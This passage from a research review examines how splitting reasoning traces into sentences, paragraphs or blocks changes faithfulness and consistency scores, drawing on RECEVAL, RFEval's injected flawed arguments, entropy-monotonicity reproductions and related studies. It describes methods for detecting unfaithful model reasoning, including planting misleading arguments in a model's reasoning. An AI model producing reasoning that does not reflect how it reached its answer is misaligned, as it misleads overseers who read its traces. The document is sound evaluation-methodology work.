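Self-consistency = 1 − max *p*(step *i* contradicts step *j*), over all pairs with *j* < *i*

The classifier that estimates *p* sees only the two steps, without the question or the sentences between them.

Prasad, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *RECEVAL*, compared smaller pieces. They treat each sentence as a step and use a parser to split it into claims, one of which is the conclusion and the rest premises. In "Gravity causes orbits, so gravity causes moon to orbit earth", the first half is the premise. One of their scores measures whether the conclusion follows from the premises in its own sentence. Another looks for contradictions, but only between conclusions, or between a conclusion and the text of the problem:

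Score for step *i* = 1 − max *p*(*r* contradicts the conclusion of step *i*), where *r* is any earlier conclusion or any part of the problem text

The trace gets the score of its worst step, as in the older method.

To test these scores, Prasad and colleagues planted errors in short explanations of science facts. They measured success with Somers' D, which is 1 if the score always ranks a sound trace above a flawed one and 0 if it does no better than chance. The contradiction check was good at finding negated steps, though its success depended on what it compared.

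| What the contradiction check compared | Negated steps | Invented facts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sentences | 0.83 | 0.12 |
| Conclusions found by the parser | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| Conclusions taken from the dataset's own annotations | 0.96 | 0.16 |

Smaller pieces helped with negations but hardly helped with invented facts, since an invented fact need not contradict anything else in the trace. In a separate comparison, leaving out the premises of earlier steps made no difference, so the gain probably came from separating each new conclusion from the rest of its sentence.

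The check also had to compare each conclusion with steps further back. When it used only the step just before, the value for negated steps fell from 0.90 to 0.79, even though these explanations are short.

Prasad and colleagues then scored the same explanations at three step sizes. For errors where two parts of the reasoning were swapped, the value was 0.28 when each step was a single claim, 0.38 when it was a sentence, and 0.13 when it was the whole explanation. Treating the whole explanation as one step made detection worse for every type of error, and they concluded that sentences work best in practice.

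This is one of the few direct comparisons of step size, but it provides little evidence about contradictions. Each value is the best result from several scores, and the contradiction check alone reached only 0.16 on swaps when each step was a sentence. The 0.38 must have come from a score that relates a conclusion to its premises. Such a score needs both in the same step, so it performs worse when every claim becomes its own step.

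Planted errors are also easier to find than natural ones. On model-written traces for grade-school arithmetic problems, the best correctness score from Prasad and colleagues reached 0.36 against human ratings of overall quality, and the best logical-inference score from Golovneva and colleagues reached 0.28.

Later work has mostly replaced the classifier with a large language model. Prasad and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5 on 50 explanations and got similar results. On negated steps, GPT-3.5 scored 0.91 and the classifier scored 0.88. A language model can read much more than two sentences at a time, which matters for traces like the next example.

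### A supposition and a mistake

A question asks for 2x, where x is a positive whole number and x² + x = 20. A model writes:

> Suppose x = 3. Then x² + x = 12. The equation needs 20, so x is not 3. With x = 4 it works, so 2x = 8.

The reasoning is sound. The model tries a value, rejects it and tries another. But a classifier given only "Suppose x = 3" and "The equation needs 20, so x is not 3" may well label them a contradiction. If it assigns that pair a contradiction probability of 0.95, the whole trace scores at most 0.05.

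If the last sentence is instead "Doubling x = 3 gives 2x = 6", the contradiction is real, because the model uses a value it has just ruled out. The table gives the results we expect from a pairwise check on the two versions.

| Steps | Sound version | Mistaken version |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | Flagged | Flagged |
| The whole trace as one step | Not flagged | Not flagged |
| Sentences rewritten to stand alone | Not flagged | Flagged |

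Neither step size separates the good trace from the bad one. Sentence-sized steps make both look inconsistent. When the whole trace is one step, there is no pair of steps to compare, so both look consistent.

The last row uses decontextualized steps, which are rewritten so that each makes sense on its own. For example, "Suppose x = 3. Then x² + x = 12" becomes "If x were 3, x² + x would be 12", which does not contradict "x is not 3".

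Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024), in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, decontextualized reasoning steps so that they could search Wikipedia for evidence about each one while building a dataset for testing systems that verify reasoning. Their rewriting model only replaced pronouns with the names they referred to, which would not help with "Suppose x = 3" because it has no pronoun. The model would have to attach the supposition to every step that depends on it and drop it afterwards.

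Rewriting could also remove a real error by turning a claim into a hypothetical. If the mistaken ending became "If x were 3, 2x would be 6", the contradiction would disappear. A study that rewrites steps should check a sample of them against the originals, particularly where the rewriting added an "if".

Another remedy is to leave the steps unchanged and show the judge the whole trace while asking about one step at a time. Jacovi and colleagues did this with human annotators, who judged each step's logic against the question and the steps before it. Agreement among annotators was still modest, at 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Jacovi and colleagues also tested automatic verifiers, which had particular trouble deciding whether a step followed from earlier ones. Splitting a trace into smaller steps requires more of these difficult judgements.

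### Conflicts that need three steps

Some contradictions don't exist in any pair of sentences:

> Ana finished before Ben. Ben finished before Carl. Carl finished before Ana.

Any two of these claims can be true together, but all three can't. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that such sets can be much larger than three, so finding no contradiction in any pair doesn't guarantee that the whole set is consistent.

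Larger steps can help here. If the first two sentences form one step, that step contradicts the third sentence, and a pairwise check can find the conflict. If all three form one step, the check has no pair to compare and misses the conflict again. So the same trace would pass with the smallest steps, fail with medium ones and pass with the largest.

He et al. instead ask a language model whether a group of claims can all be true, then narrow the group down to the smallest set that conflicts. This finds conflicts among any number of claims without fixing a step size in advance. They also found that giving the model all the claims at once works less well as the number of claims grows, so giving a judge a very long trace may work poorly too.

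The method was tested on claims from fact-checking datasets and retrieved documents. Reasoning traces would be harder because the theory behind the method assumes that adding a claim can't remove a conflict. That is true of plain assertions, but in a trace, adding the word "Suppose" or the sentence "Wait, that was wrong" can remove a conflict, so the steps would probably need rewriting first.

### Stances instead of contradictions

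Han and colleagues avoid most of these difficulties by comparing only the stances of an output's parts and ignoring smaller disagreements. Their benchmark, *RFEval*, has 7,186 items from seven tasks. Each item includes a flawed argument for a wrong answer, which OpenAI's o3 wrote and GPT-5 screened for plausibility.

They ran twelve open-weight models on every item twice. The first run was normal. In the second, they placed the flawed argument at the start of the model's reasoning, as if the model had written it, and let the model continue. A model counts as faithful on an item if it meets three conditions:

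- **Stance consistency without the argument.** No part of the first output changes stance without identifying a flaw that justifies the change.
- **Stance consistency with the argument.** The same rule applies to the second output, with the injected argument counted as its first part.
- **Causal influence.** Either the model's reasoning or its answer supports a different option in the second run than in the first.

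The combined score is the percentage of items that meet all three. Han and colleagues leave out items where the flawed argument supports the option the model's own reasoning already favoured, because they would expect no change there.

Under the third condition, a model that openly points out the flaw in the injected argument and returns to its usual answer counts as unfaithful, because its answer shows no causal influence from the argument. A low score can therefore mean that a model is hard to mislead. Cutting the reasoning into smaller steps wouldn't affect this kind of failure.

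Averaged over all models, 50.3% of outputs were faithful. Qwen3-32B scored highest, at 73.3%, and Magistral-Small lowest, at 26.1%. In two model families, versions trained with both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning scored 10 to 14 points lower than versions trained with supervised fine-tuning alone.

Most models failed mainly because their stances became inconsistent after the injection. In the normal runs, 99% of Qwen3-32B's outputs were consistent, as were 93% of those from a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. These outputs had at most three parts, so the stance could change in at most two places.

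The stance labels came from o3. They agreed well with those of human annotators, with an F1 score of 0.95, and o3 was 94% accurate at recognising when a model had identified a flaw. But the annotators labelled whole blocks of reasoning, explanations and answers, so we can't assume o3 would do as well with single paragraphs, many of which have no obvious stance.

### The same reasoning cut into steps

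In a pilot, Han and colleagues repeated the scoring with smaller steps for two models, Qwen3-32B and R1-Llama-8B (another distilled version of DeepSeek-R1). They cut the reasoning at newlines and numbered list items, and applied the same stance rule to each pair of consecutive steps.

| Percentage faithful | R1-Llama-8B, one block | R1-Llama-8B, steps | Qwen3-32B, one block | Qwen3-32B, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
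| Mathematical reasoning | 33.0 | 18.2 | 47.9 | 35.9 |
| All seven tasks | 58.5 | 30.7 | 73.3 | 47.2 |

Both models were judged faithful in most cases when the reasoning was treated as one block, but unfaithful in most cases when it was split into smaller steps.

The two models stayed in the same order, and the gap between them grew only from 15 points to 16. This is weak evidence about the full ranking, since twelve models form 66 pairs and the pilot tested one. Some other pairs are much closer. For example, R1-Llama-8B scored only 0.3 points below MiMo-RL-Zero, so a slightly different loss for either model could easily have reversed their order.

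The larger number of checks could account for the whole drop. If each additional check failed 2% of the time, about 32 additional checks across the two runs would explain R1-Llama-8B's drop, and about 22 would explain Qwen3-32B's.

But the results for mathematics suggest that the number of checks doesn't fully explain the loss. After the injection, the models wrote more for mathematics than for any other task except code. R1-Llama-8B averaged 567 tokens on mathematics and between 89 and 403 on the five shorter tasks, while Qwen3-32B averaged 902 and between 47 and 385. More text should mean more steps and a bigger loss, but the mathematics score fell by 45% for R1-Llama-8B and 25% for Qwen3-32B, less than the overall scores, which fell by 47% and 36%.

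Code, which had much longer outputs, can't explain the difference for Qwen3-32B. Assuming the pilot used the same items as the main study, the five tasks with shorter outputs lost at least 34% of their combined score, even if the code score fell to zero. For R1-Llama-8B, the same calculation gives a loss of at least 45%, about the same as for mathematics.

One possible reason is that models discuss the options in turn on multiple-choice legal questions and similar tasks. A paragraph on option A followed by one on option B can look like a change of stance when the model is only covering each option. The mathematics outputs that passed the block test may also have been mostly short, with fewer steps that could fail.

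The mathematics scores suggest that o3 did not consistently label lines of arithmetic "I don't know". If it had, it would have found changes of stance everywhere and almost no mathematics output would have passed, but more than a third of Qwen3-32B's did.

### Whether the pattern across tasks survived

Han and colleagues argue that the absolute scores matter less than the pattern across tasks, which they say is broadly preserved. The pattern with the reasoning as one block was as follows.

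| Task | R1-Llama-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Paper review (accept or reject) | 94.5 | 91.5 |
| Legal decisions | 79.0 | 89.9 |
| Context understanding (biomedical abstracts) | 64.6 | 77.7 |
| Table reasoning | 57.7 | 89.8 |
| Logical reasoning | 55.8 | 88.6 |
| Mathematical reasoning | 33.0 | 47.9 |
| Code generation | 26.5 | 24.7 |

They report that code and mathematics remained the hardest tasks with smaller steps, and that legal decisions and context understanding remained among the easier ones. They also calculated the rank correlation between the two sets of scores, which is 1 if the tasks are in the same order and around 0 if the orders are unrelated. It was 0.57 for R1-Llama-8B and 0.68 for Qwen3-32B.

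Each correlation compares only seven tasks. The values confirm this, since rankings of seven tasks without ties can produce both 0.57 and 0.68, while rankings of six or eight can't produce both. Neither correlation is significant at the 5% level, which requires at least 0.786 with seven tasks. If the two orders were unrelated, a correlation at least as far from zero as R1-Llama-8B's would occur about 20% of the time, and one at least as far from zero as Qwen3-32B's about 11% of the time.

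The pattern may still be present, because seven tasks are too few to detect anything but a very close match. Both correlations are positive, but they aren't independent evidence because the models faced the same tasks.

A correlation of 0.68 would result if, for example, four of the seven tasks moved two places in the ranking and two moved one place. This may not matter much for Qwen3-32B, because its top four tasks were within three points of each other, and reordering those four alone could produce the whole disagreement.

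For R1-Llama-8B, smaller steps must have reversed the order of at least two tasks that were 14 or more points apart when the reasoning was scored as one block. If only tasks less than 14 points apart had changed places, the correlation would have been at least 0.82, but it was 0.57.

Both models scored as less faithful in mathematics than overall at both step sizes, but the gap was about half as large with smaller steps. With one block, mathematics was 25 points below the overall score for both models. With smaller steps, it was 13 points below for R1-Llama-8B and 11 for Qwen3-32B.

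The pilot only partly supports the claim that "the pattern is preserved". Code and mathematics are the hardest tasks at both step sizes, at least for these two models. But how the reasoning is divided into steps changes the order of the other five tasks and the gap between them and the two hardest.

### What a single block can and can't detect

Han and colleagues give two reasons for keeping the single block as their main measure. Rules for finding steps are fragile and don't transfer well between models with different formatting. Users also typically take in the reasoning as one argument for the answer.

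The first reason is strong for a study of twelve models, which differ in how much they write and where they put blank lines. It is especially important for the finding about reinforcement learning, because a training method could lower a step-by-step score just by making traces longer.

The second reason is less convincing. A user checking whether an answer is justified may well read the whole trace, but a developer looking for signs of trouble often cares about a single passage, which a block can hide.

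One of the paper's own examples of a faithful output shows how. The question is how many abelian groups of order 16 have the property that four copies of any element add up to zero. In its explanation, the distilled model R1-Qwen-32B correctly writes that every element's order must divide 4. A few lines later, it rules out a group because its elements have order 2. But 2 divides 4, so the explanation contradicts itself, and the model arrives at two groups when the answer is three. The output still counts as consistent because the reasoning, the explanation and the answer all support "two".

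Smaller steps might not have helped the stance check here, because rejecting that group is consistent with the answer "two". A pairwise contradiction check on sentences would be more likely to find the contradiction, provided the judge used the fact that 2 divides 4.

In another example, smaller steps would probably have changed the result. Magistral-Small answers a question about which circumstances make a confession inadmissible in court. The injected argument supports option C, that the suspect was not in custody. The model's reasoning rejects this argument and settles on A, that the statement was involuntary. It then turns to whether the examiners expect C, moves on to D, and finally returns to A. Han and colleagues present this as a faithful self-correction.

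Scored as one block, the reasoning passes because it supports A and identifies the flaw in the injected argument. Scored step by step, it goes from A to C to D and back to A, and its guess about what examiners expect doesn't identify a flaw in the case for A. Whether this should count as a failure depends on what the reader wants to know. The final answer follows from the legal argument, but a reader checking whether the model was trying to guess the expected answer would want the switches to C and D flagged.

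The step-by-step version also makes the opposite mistake. It compares each step only with the next, and a change of stance has to point to a flaw in the step just before it. If a model writes "Wait, the tax rate I used at the start was wrong" ten paragraphs after the error, a strict evaluator would reject this valid correction because the flaw is not in the preceding paragraph. The pilot's scores therefore probably underestimate how often the two models keep a coherent stance, while the block scores probably overestimate it.

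A test can examine steps within the reasoning without requiring every step to pass. In *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2025) insert a counterfactual step into a model's reasoning and check whether it influences the later steps and the conclusion. They test separately whether the final answer depends on the reasoning. If such a test inserts one step per trace, it produces one result per trace, so longer traces don't automatically look less faithful. The length of the inserted step could still matter, since a paragraph of bad reasoning is more likely to affect what follows than a sentence is.

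## Replications and robustness checks on related measures

Researchers also split traces into steps for purposes other than testing faithfulness, such as predicting whether an answer is correct or labeling what each step does. A few of these studies have changed the segmentation rule, as the *RFEval* pilot did for stance checks. Their results suggest which kinds of findings would still hold if a faithfulness test changed its rule in the same way.

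Zhao's entropy test is the most useful case because it works much like early answering. It cuts the trace after each step and has the model answer from there. Cochran later reproduced it, cutting the trace at different points.

### Entropy that falls at every step

Zhao calculates the entropy of the five answers sampled after each step as:

H = −Σ *p*(*a*) ln *p*(*a*), over all answers *a*

Here *p*(*a*) is the share of completions that give answer *a*, so H ranges from 0 to 1.61. A trace is monotone if H never rises by more than a tiny tolerance.

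The lamp passage ends with a correction from 200 minutes to 185. Suppose a model completes it as follows.

| Cut after | Five sampled answers | H |
|---|---|---|
| "480 / 96 = 5" | 185, 185, 200, 200, 240 | 1.05 |
| "200 minutes in all" | 200, 200, 200, 200, 185 | 0.50 |
| "so I should take that off:" | 185, 185, 185, 200, 200 | 0.67 |
| "200 − 15 = 185" | 185, 185, 185, 185, 185 | 0 |

When the trace is cut at blank lines, entropy rises from 0.50 to 0.67 in the middle of the correction, so the trace fails. Cutting only before "So", "Wait" and "Therefore" removes the third entropy measurement, and the trace passes. The reasoning was sound, since the model was fixing a mistake.

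A monotone trace isn't necessarily faithful. If a model knows the answer before it starts writing, all five completions agree at every cut and the trace passes. Early answering would give the same trace an area over the curve of 0, which suggests that the model didn't need the reasoning.

Zhao found that monotone traces more often reach the correct answer. On the full GSM8K test set, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, answered 93.2% of problems correctly when its trace was monotone and 81.7% when it was not. On MATH-500, the figures were 63.7% and 30.4%. The model's traces were monotone on 68.1% of GSM8K problems and 27.0% of MATH-500 problems.

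A run on 300 GSM8K questions gave a larger gap of 21.9 points, but it is hard to reconcile with the full run. The same model got 63.0% right in the small run and 89.5% in the full one, and chance would explain only a few points of that difference. Three more runs of 300 questions gave gaps of 5.2, 8.3 and 13.8 points. The full runs are therefore a better baseline for judging a reproduction.

### A robustness check without new cuts

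Zhao describes the result as robust to segmentation. The original rule split traces at labels such as "Step 1:", or at blank lines or sentence ends when a trace had no labels. To check whether this fallback affected the result, Zhao dropped every trace with fewer than three steps from the 300-question run. The gap stayed at 21.9 points.

This check doesn't test the effect of granularity, because every remaining trace kept its original cuts. It could hardly have changed the gap, because it removed only ten traces. The reported shares imply that all ten were monotone, so removing them would have left the gap between 20.5 and 25.2 points whether their answers were all right or all wrong. The check also doesn't isolate the fallback rule, since a trace without labels can easily contain more than three sentences.

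Comparing traces by length is more informative. In the same run, 81.2% of traces with at most three steps were monotone, compared with 64.7% of traces with six or more. The extra checks in longer traces would produce this pattern, but so could harder questions, which tend to have longer traces.

Zhao also varied the number of completions sampled at each step. The share of monotone traces fell from 84.3% with three completions to 69.8% with ten, because more samples reveal more disagreement, but the accuracy gap stayed between 21 and 23 points. The share of monotone traces can therefore change considerably even when the cuts stay the same.

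### A reproduction with different cuts

Cochran registered an analysis plan in August 2026, before running the main experiments. The reproduction used the complete GSM8K and MATH-500 test sets and four open models. It split traces into steps at blank lines, with at most eight steps per trace, and excluded traces with fewer than two usable readings, which leave nothing to compare.

| Model and questions | Excluded | Monotone | Accuracy gap in points (95% interval) |
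|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 1.7% | 56.3% | +9.6 (6 to 14) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 0.2% | 14.6% | +27.5 (17 to 38) |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 14.0% | 69.3% | +20.7 (15 to 27) |
| Mistral-7B, MATH-500 | 8.6% | 30.2% | +7.5 (1 to 14) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 0.2% | 51.1% | +21.9 (18 to 26) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 1.6% | 15.7% | +21.9 (9 to 33) |
| Distilled R1, 7 billion parameters, GSM8K | 0.0% | 1.3% | +48.9 (29 to 67) |
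| Distilled R1, 7 billion parameters, MATH-500 | 0.0% | 0.6% | +10.0 (−26 to 78) |

For Qwen, the original accuracy gaps of 11.5 and 33.3 points both lie inside the new intervals. But the share of monotone traces fell from 68.1% to 56.3% on GSM8K and from 27.0% to 14.6% on MATH-500.

For the distilled model, only 17 GSM8K traces and 3 MATH-500 traces were monotone. Three traces are too few to establish whether the gap on MATH-500 is positive. The number of rises still predicted correctness for every model on both question sets, with correlations between −0.11 and −0.34.

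Most faithfulness tests have no close equivalent to the accuracy gap, because it compares a property of the trace with an answer key, and no such key exists for whether a trace is faithful. These tests typically report the share of traces that pass, or an average over steps. The monotone share is therefore the number in this reproduction that most resembles a faithfulness score, and it nearly halved on MATH-500.

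### Seven settings changed together

We can't attribute the lower share to segmentation alone, because Cochran lists seven settings that differed from the original. But some of them are unlikely causes.

| Setting | Zhao | Cochran | Could it have lowered the monotone share? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling temperature for the trace | 0.1 | 0.7 | Possibly |
| Length limit | 512 tokens | 600 tokens | Unlikely |
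| Segmentation rule | Step labels, otherwise blank lines or sentences | Blank lines | Possibly |
| Maximum number of steps | None | 8 | No |
| Software that runs the model | Hugging Face transformers | vLLM | Possibly |
| How the test reads MATH-500 answers | Number at the end | Last boxed expression | Possibly, on MATH-500 |
| Which answer must be correct | Apparently the trace's own | Majority of the last five completions | No |

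When Cochran raised the length limit to 1,280 tokens for Qwen on MATH-500, the monotone share was 14.4%, almost the same as before, and the accuracy gap was 25.4 points. The maximum of eight steps can only have raised the share, since merging steps can't create a rise in entropy. The accuracy gap depends on which answer must be correct, but the entropy doesn't.

How answers are extracted could affect the results on MATH-500. A rule that takes the last number might extract 3 from both 1/3 and 2/3. Completions that disagree would then seem to agree, and more traces could pass. This could be one reason for the higher share in the original study, but neither study measured it.

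Cochran suggests that different step counts lowered the share, but that explanation doesn't fit GSM8K very well. Zhao's 300-question run averaged 4.9 readings per trace, and Qwen's median in the reproduction was five, so the counts were similar. The placement of the cuts could still have affected the share, and so could the higher temperature, which makes the model's wording more random.

In one comparison, only the number of checks changed. Cochran rescored the same traces using only the first two comparisons between readings, and Qwen's monotone share rose from 56.3% to 65.6% on GSM8K and from 14.6% to 38.5% on MATH-500.

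The accuracy gap also shrank, from 9.6 to 4.9 points on GSM8K and from 27.5 to 6.0 on MATH-500, so it can change with the cut points. But this comparison discards the later part of each trace. Larger steps would instead spread fewer readings over the whole trace, and the gap might then shrink much less.

The registered plan included a direct test of segmentation, with cuts at newlines, at sentence ends and every 40 tokens, but Cochran did not run this test.

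### Two models change places

The two studies differ on which model produces monotone traces more often. In Zhao's 300-question runs, 73.7% of Qwen's traces were monotone, compared with 39.7% of Mistral's. In Cochran's reproduction, the GSM8K figures were 56.3% for Qwen and 69.3% for Mistral.

The excluded traces don't explain the reversal. If all 185 of Mistral's excluded traces had failed, 60% of its traces would still have been monotone, which is more than Qwen's share.

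Formatting is a more likely cause. The reproduction's prompt told the models to put each step on its own line, but the segmentation rule required a blank line between steps. Mistral often used single newlines, as instructed, so the rule merged several of its steps into one. To find out why traces were being excluded, Cochran reran 100 questions on Mistral and saved the text. The rule excluded 14 traces, 13 of which had fewer than two steps when split at blank lines. Splitting at every newline would have given all 14 at least two steps.

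The same mismatch made it easier for the remaining Mistral traces to pass, because the median trace had only two comparisons. If comparisons are independent, five per trace would lower Mistral's share from 69% to about 40%, close to the original figure. Zhao doesn't report how many steps Mistral wrote, so we can't tell whether the number of comparisons caused the difference, only that it could produce one this large.

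The other settings changed for both models, although a higher temperature might affect one model more than the other. The reversal is therefore good but indirect evidence that a segmentation rule can change a ranking. A faithfulness test could have the same problem if it compares models that format their output differently, especially if it requires every step to pass. Excluding traces could add further bias, because the test would drop those of whichever model leaves out blank lines.

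Cochran measured Mistral on GSM8K and Qwen on the harder MATH-500, so part of the gap between Mistral's median of 2 blank-line steps and Qwen's 7 comes from the questions rather than the models' formatting.

### Merged endings and missing last readings

The limit of eight steps kept the number of completions down, since a 40-step trace would have needed about 205. For longer traces, Cochran merged everything from the eighth step onward into one step. About half of Qwen's MATH-500 traces had at least eight blank-line steps, and the longest had 55. The last step could therefore range from a single sentence to most of a trace's reasoning.

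The reading after the last step was also usually missing from finished traces, because a model that has already stated its answer produces empty completions. In a rerun of 100 MATH-500 questions with Qwen, the last reading was missing from 65 of the 67 finished traces and from none of the 33 that had hit the length limit.

These two problems can combine. Suppose a finished trace has 20 blank-line steps and the last 13 are merged into one. If the reading after that merged step is missing, the last usable reading comes after step 7, and the test misses any change in the model's answer during the final 13 steps.

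Missing readings matter most for scores that use the last reading. Zhao found that the total fall in entropy, from the first reading to the last, hardly predicts whether an answer is correct on GSM8K (correlation −0.06). Cochran found almost the same for Qwen on GSM8K (−0.02), but a clear correlation on MATH-500 (+0.41), where Zhao had not measured it. The missing readings might contribute to the MATH-500 result, because the last reading covers different parts of the reasoning in finished and unfinished traces. Cochran did not keep enough text from the main runs to test this.

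An early-answering test that lets the model continue freely could lose its last readings in the same way. It would then miss late changes and tend to place the model's commitment to an answer too early. Asking directly for the final answer at each cut avoids the empty completions, but merging the end of a long trace would still hide changes within the merged part.

### Labels for paragraphs and sentences

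*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (December 2025) sorts the steps of a trace into 17 categories by what they do, such as deduction, organising information and checking earlier work. A step can belong to several categories. Gemini 2.5 Flash assigned most of the labels. The main analysis treats paragraphs as steps, but the researchers also split 100 traces into sentences. This produced 63% more steps and raised the share of steps with only one category from 73.2% to 89.0%.

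The categories' shares changed much less, by 6.15% at most. Either segmentation would give a rough picture of how a model's reasoning is divided among the categories.

Smaller differences need more careful interpretation. One of the main findings in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* is that organising information makes up a larger share of steps when the answer is correct. The difference is just over 4 percentage points in the main analysis and 1.1 points in a separate table for machine-labelled traces. Switching to sentences as steps lowered the overall share by 3.34%, which is close to the first difference and about three times the second.

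The finding would hold if splitting the traces into sentences lowered the share equally for correct and incorrect answers. We can't tell whether it did, because the segmentation check gives figures only for all 100 traces together. A faithfulness study that checks its segmentation should repeat the comparison behind its conclusions, not just the overall distribution.

The choice of traces also affected the share of paragraphs with a single category, which was 82.2% in the full dataset and 73.2% in the 100 traces used for this check. That nine-point difference is more than half the 15.8-point rise from switching to sentences within the 100 traces. Comparing sentences from the 100 traces with paragraphs from the full dataset would have shown a rise of only 6.8 points.

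The study also measures where in a trace each kind of step occurs. Hypotheses come later in traces with incorrect answers, on average 47% of the way through the steps, compared with 35% in traces with correct answers. These positions can change when the same text is split into steps differently. For example, suppose a trace has 100 paragraphs, each counted as a step, and a hypothesis is at step 40. If splitting by sentence divides each of the 60 later paragraphs in two but leaves the earlier ones whole, the hypothesis is at step 40 of 160, and its position falls from 40% to 25%. A commitment point measured in steps would shift in the same way.

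In its experiment most like a faithfulness test, *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* replaces a step with an incompatible one, lets the model continue, and checks whether it still reaches the correct answer. The results suggest that many steps are unnecessary, but the experiment covers only ten questions. The sentence-level check covers the category labels but not this experiment. Even if the labels are stable, the results of edits may not be, because removing a sentence can have a very different effect from removing a paragraph with the same label.

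### Jumps in uncertainty

Gwak and colleagues measure how evenly uncertainty is spread across a trace. For each step, they average the model's uncertainty about the next token, then rescale these averages to run from 0 to 1. One of their scores counts the changes between neighbouring steps that lie more than three standard deviations from the trace's average change. Another is the variance of the rescaled averages, which is high when the model is much more uncertain in a few steps than in the rest.

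Gwak and colleagues sampled five traces for each question and used these scores to choose one. For a 7-billion-parameter distilled R1 model on AIME 2025, choosing the trace with the fewest jumps gave 53% accuracy and choosing the one with the most gave 27%, compared with an average of 40% over all traces. High variance was also associated with correct answers for this model. For these results, they split traces into steps at blank lines, and they state that their findings are robust to other segmentation rules.

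The formula for jumps limits how far that can hold for very large steps. Among *n* changes, none can be more than √(*n* − 1) standard deviations from their mean, so a jump of more than three standard deviations needs at least 11 changes, and therefore 12 steps. With windows of 2,048 tokens, one of the alternatives in the paper, only traces longer than 22,528 tokens have 12 steps, and all other traces would tie at zero jumps.

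Gwak and colleagues also tried a lower threshold of two standard deviations, which reduces the minimum to seven steps, or just over 12,288 tokens. The variance has no such minimum, so researchers can use large windows to test it on much shorter traces.

Little of this carries over to faithfulness tests. The scores involve no truncation or editing, and they compare traces that one model wrote for the same question, which probably have similar formatting. Tests that compare models or tasks can't rely on that similarity. The minimum number of steps is still a useful warning, because a threshold based on variation within a trace can make a result impossible when the steps are large enough, and readers couldn't tell why from a table of zeros.

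### Dependence outside the stated support

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, measure faithfulness directly. For each step, they identify its support, a minimal set of earlier steps from which it follows. They then estimate how much the model's prediction of the step depends on its support and how much on other earlier steps. They do the same for the final answer. The score for a trace is a ratio:

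Unfaithfulness = dependence outside the support / total dependence on earlier steps

When the answer depended more on steps outside its support, the model tended to be less certain. Unfaithfulness was only weakly or inconsistently related to whether the answer was correct.

Step size affects which earlier text falls outside a step's support, meaning the steps it follows from. Suppose step 3 follows from step 1 alone, but the model's prediction of step 3 also depends on step 2. The dependence on step 2 counts as unfaithful. If we merge steps 1 and 2, the merged step becomes the support, so the same dependence counts as faithful.

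The coarsest split treats the whole trace as one step. If the answer follows from the trace but not from the question alone, the trace is the answer's support, and the unfaithfulness is 0 whatever the model did.

Smaller merges can also raise the unfaithfulness score. When two steps become one, the dependence between them is no longer counted in the total. Suppose 1 unit of dependence out of 10 is unfaithful, and a merge removes 5 units of faithful dependence. The score then doubles from 10% to 20%, although the model's behaviour is the same.

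Liu and colleagues also ran their measures without prescribing a format for the steps. This is a reasonable check of whether the measures work on reasoning the model lays out itself, but it can't isolate the effect of segmentation. A different instruction leads the model to write a different trace, which may contain more reasoning, fewer restatements or another answer. A change in the unfaithfulness score could come from the model's reasoning, from how the trace is divided into steps, or from both. If the score stayed the same, the two effects might have cancelled out.

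### Signs and levels

The direction of the main relationships was the most stable result. Monotone traces were still more accurate where there were enough to compare, and traces with more rises in entropy were still less accurate. The broad distribution of step categories also held. The sizes of the measured values were less stable. The share of monotone traces fell, exclusions reached 14% for one model, and the share of steps with a single category rose by almost 16 percentage points.

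One reason for the difference is that the comparison between correct and incorrect answers uses traces from the same model, split into steps by the same rule. If the rule misses some rises in entropy, it probably misses them in both groups, which can make the difference between the groups less clear but will seldom reverse it. An absolute share is not compared with a second group, so the missed rises affect it directly.

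Comparisons between models are less robust to a change in segmentation, because one rule can split two models' traces very differently. The ranking of Qwen and Mistral reversed, for example, even though monotone traces were more accurate for both models in both studies. A claim such as "traces with this property are more often correct" is therefore more likely to hold under a new segmentation than "this model is more faithful than that one". A claim that most traces are unfaithful is even less robust when the unfaithful share is close to one half.

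## How to check whether a finding survives a different segmentation

Most comparisons so far changed something besides the segmentation, such as the model, the prompt or the traces themselves. A researcher can avoid this by saving a study's traces, segmenting them by several different rules, and scoring them again under each rule.

### Keep the traces and change only the cuts

Generating new traces for each segmentation rule would add a lot of noise. Cochran ran Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500 twice, with the same sampling temperature but different length limits. The two runs gave the same predicted answer on 47.6% of problems and the same full series of entropy readings on 3.0%. A segmentation effect would have to be large to be distinguishable from this variation.

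Each segmentation rule should produce a list of positions in the saved text. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026), a study of backtracking in 6,000 traces, stores the first and last character of every segment along with its word count. If a model splits the trace, the researcher should also check that the joined segments reproduce it exactly, a condition *Apriel-Reasoner* sets in its segmentation prompt, because a reworded step could change the score.

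At least two of the rules should be nested, so that every paragraph cut is also a sentence cut. A sentence tokenizer doesn't guarantee this, because paragraphs can end in a colon or an equation. In the lamp passage, the seven blank-line cuts and the seven full-stop cuts have only one in common. A rule that cuts at both would make 13 cuts and so 14 steps, and merging those steps into the 8 paragraphs would only remove cuts.

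If the test uses a judge model or samples its answers at random, the researcher should also score the original segmentation twice. The difference between the two scores shows how much the score varies when the segmentation stays the same.

### Separating number, length and placement

A few artificial segmentations can separate the effects of the number, length and placement of steps. The numbers below are for a trace with 182 sentences in 112 paragraphs, which are the averages in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*.

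| Comparison | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| All 182 sentences and a random 112 of them | Length of each tested step | Number of tests |
| A random 112 sentences and 112 random blocks | Number of tests | Length |
| 112 random blocks and the 112 real paragraphs | Number and lengths | Placement |
| 182 sentences and the same cuts moved a few tokens | Number and, nearly, lengths | Whether cuts fall inside sentences |

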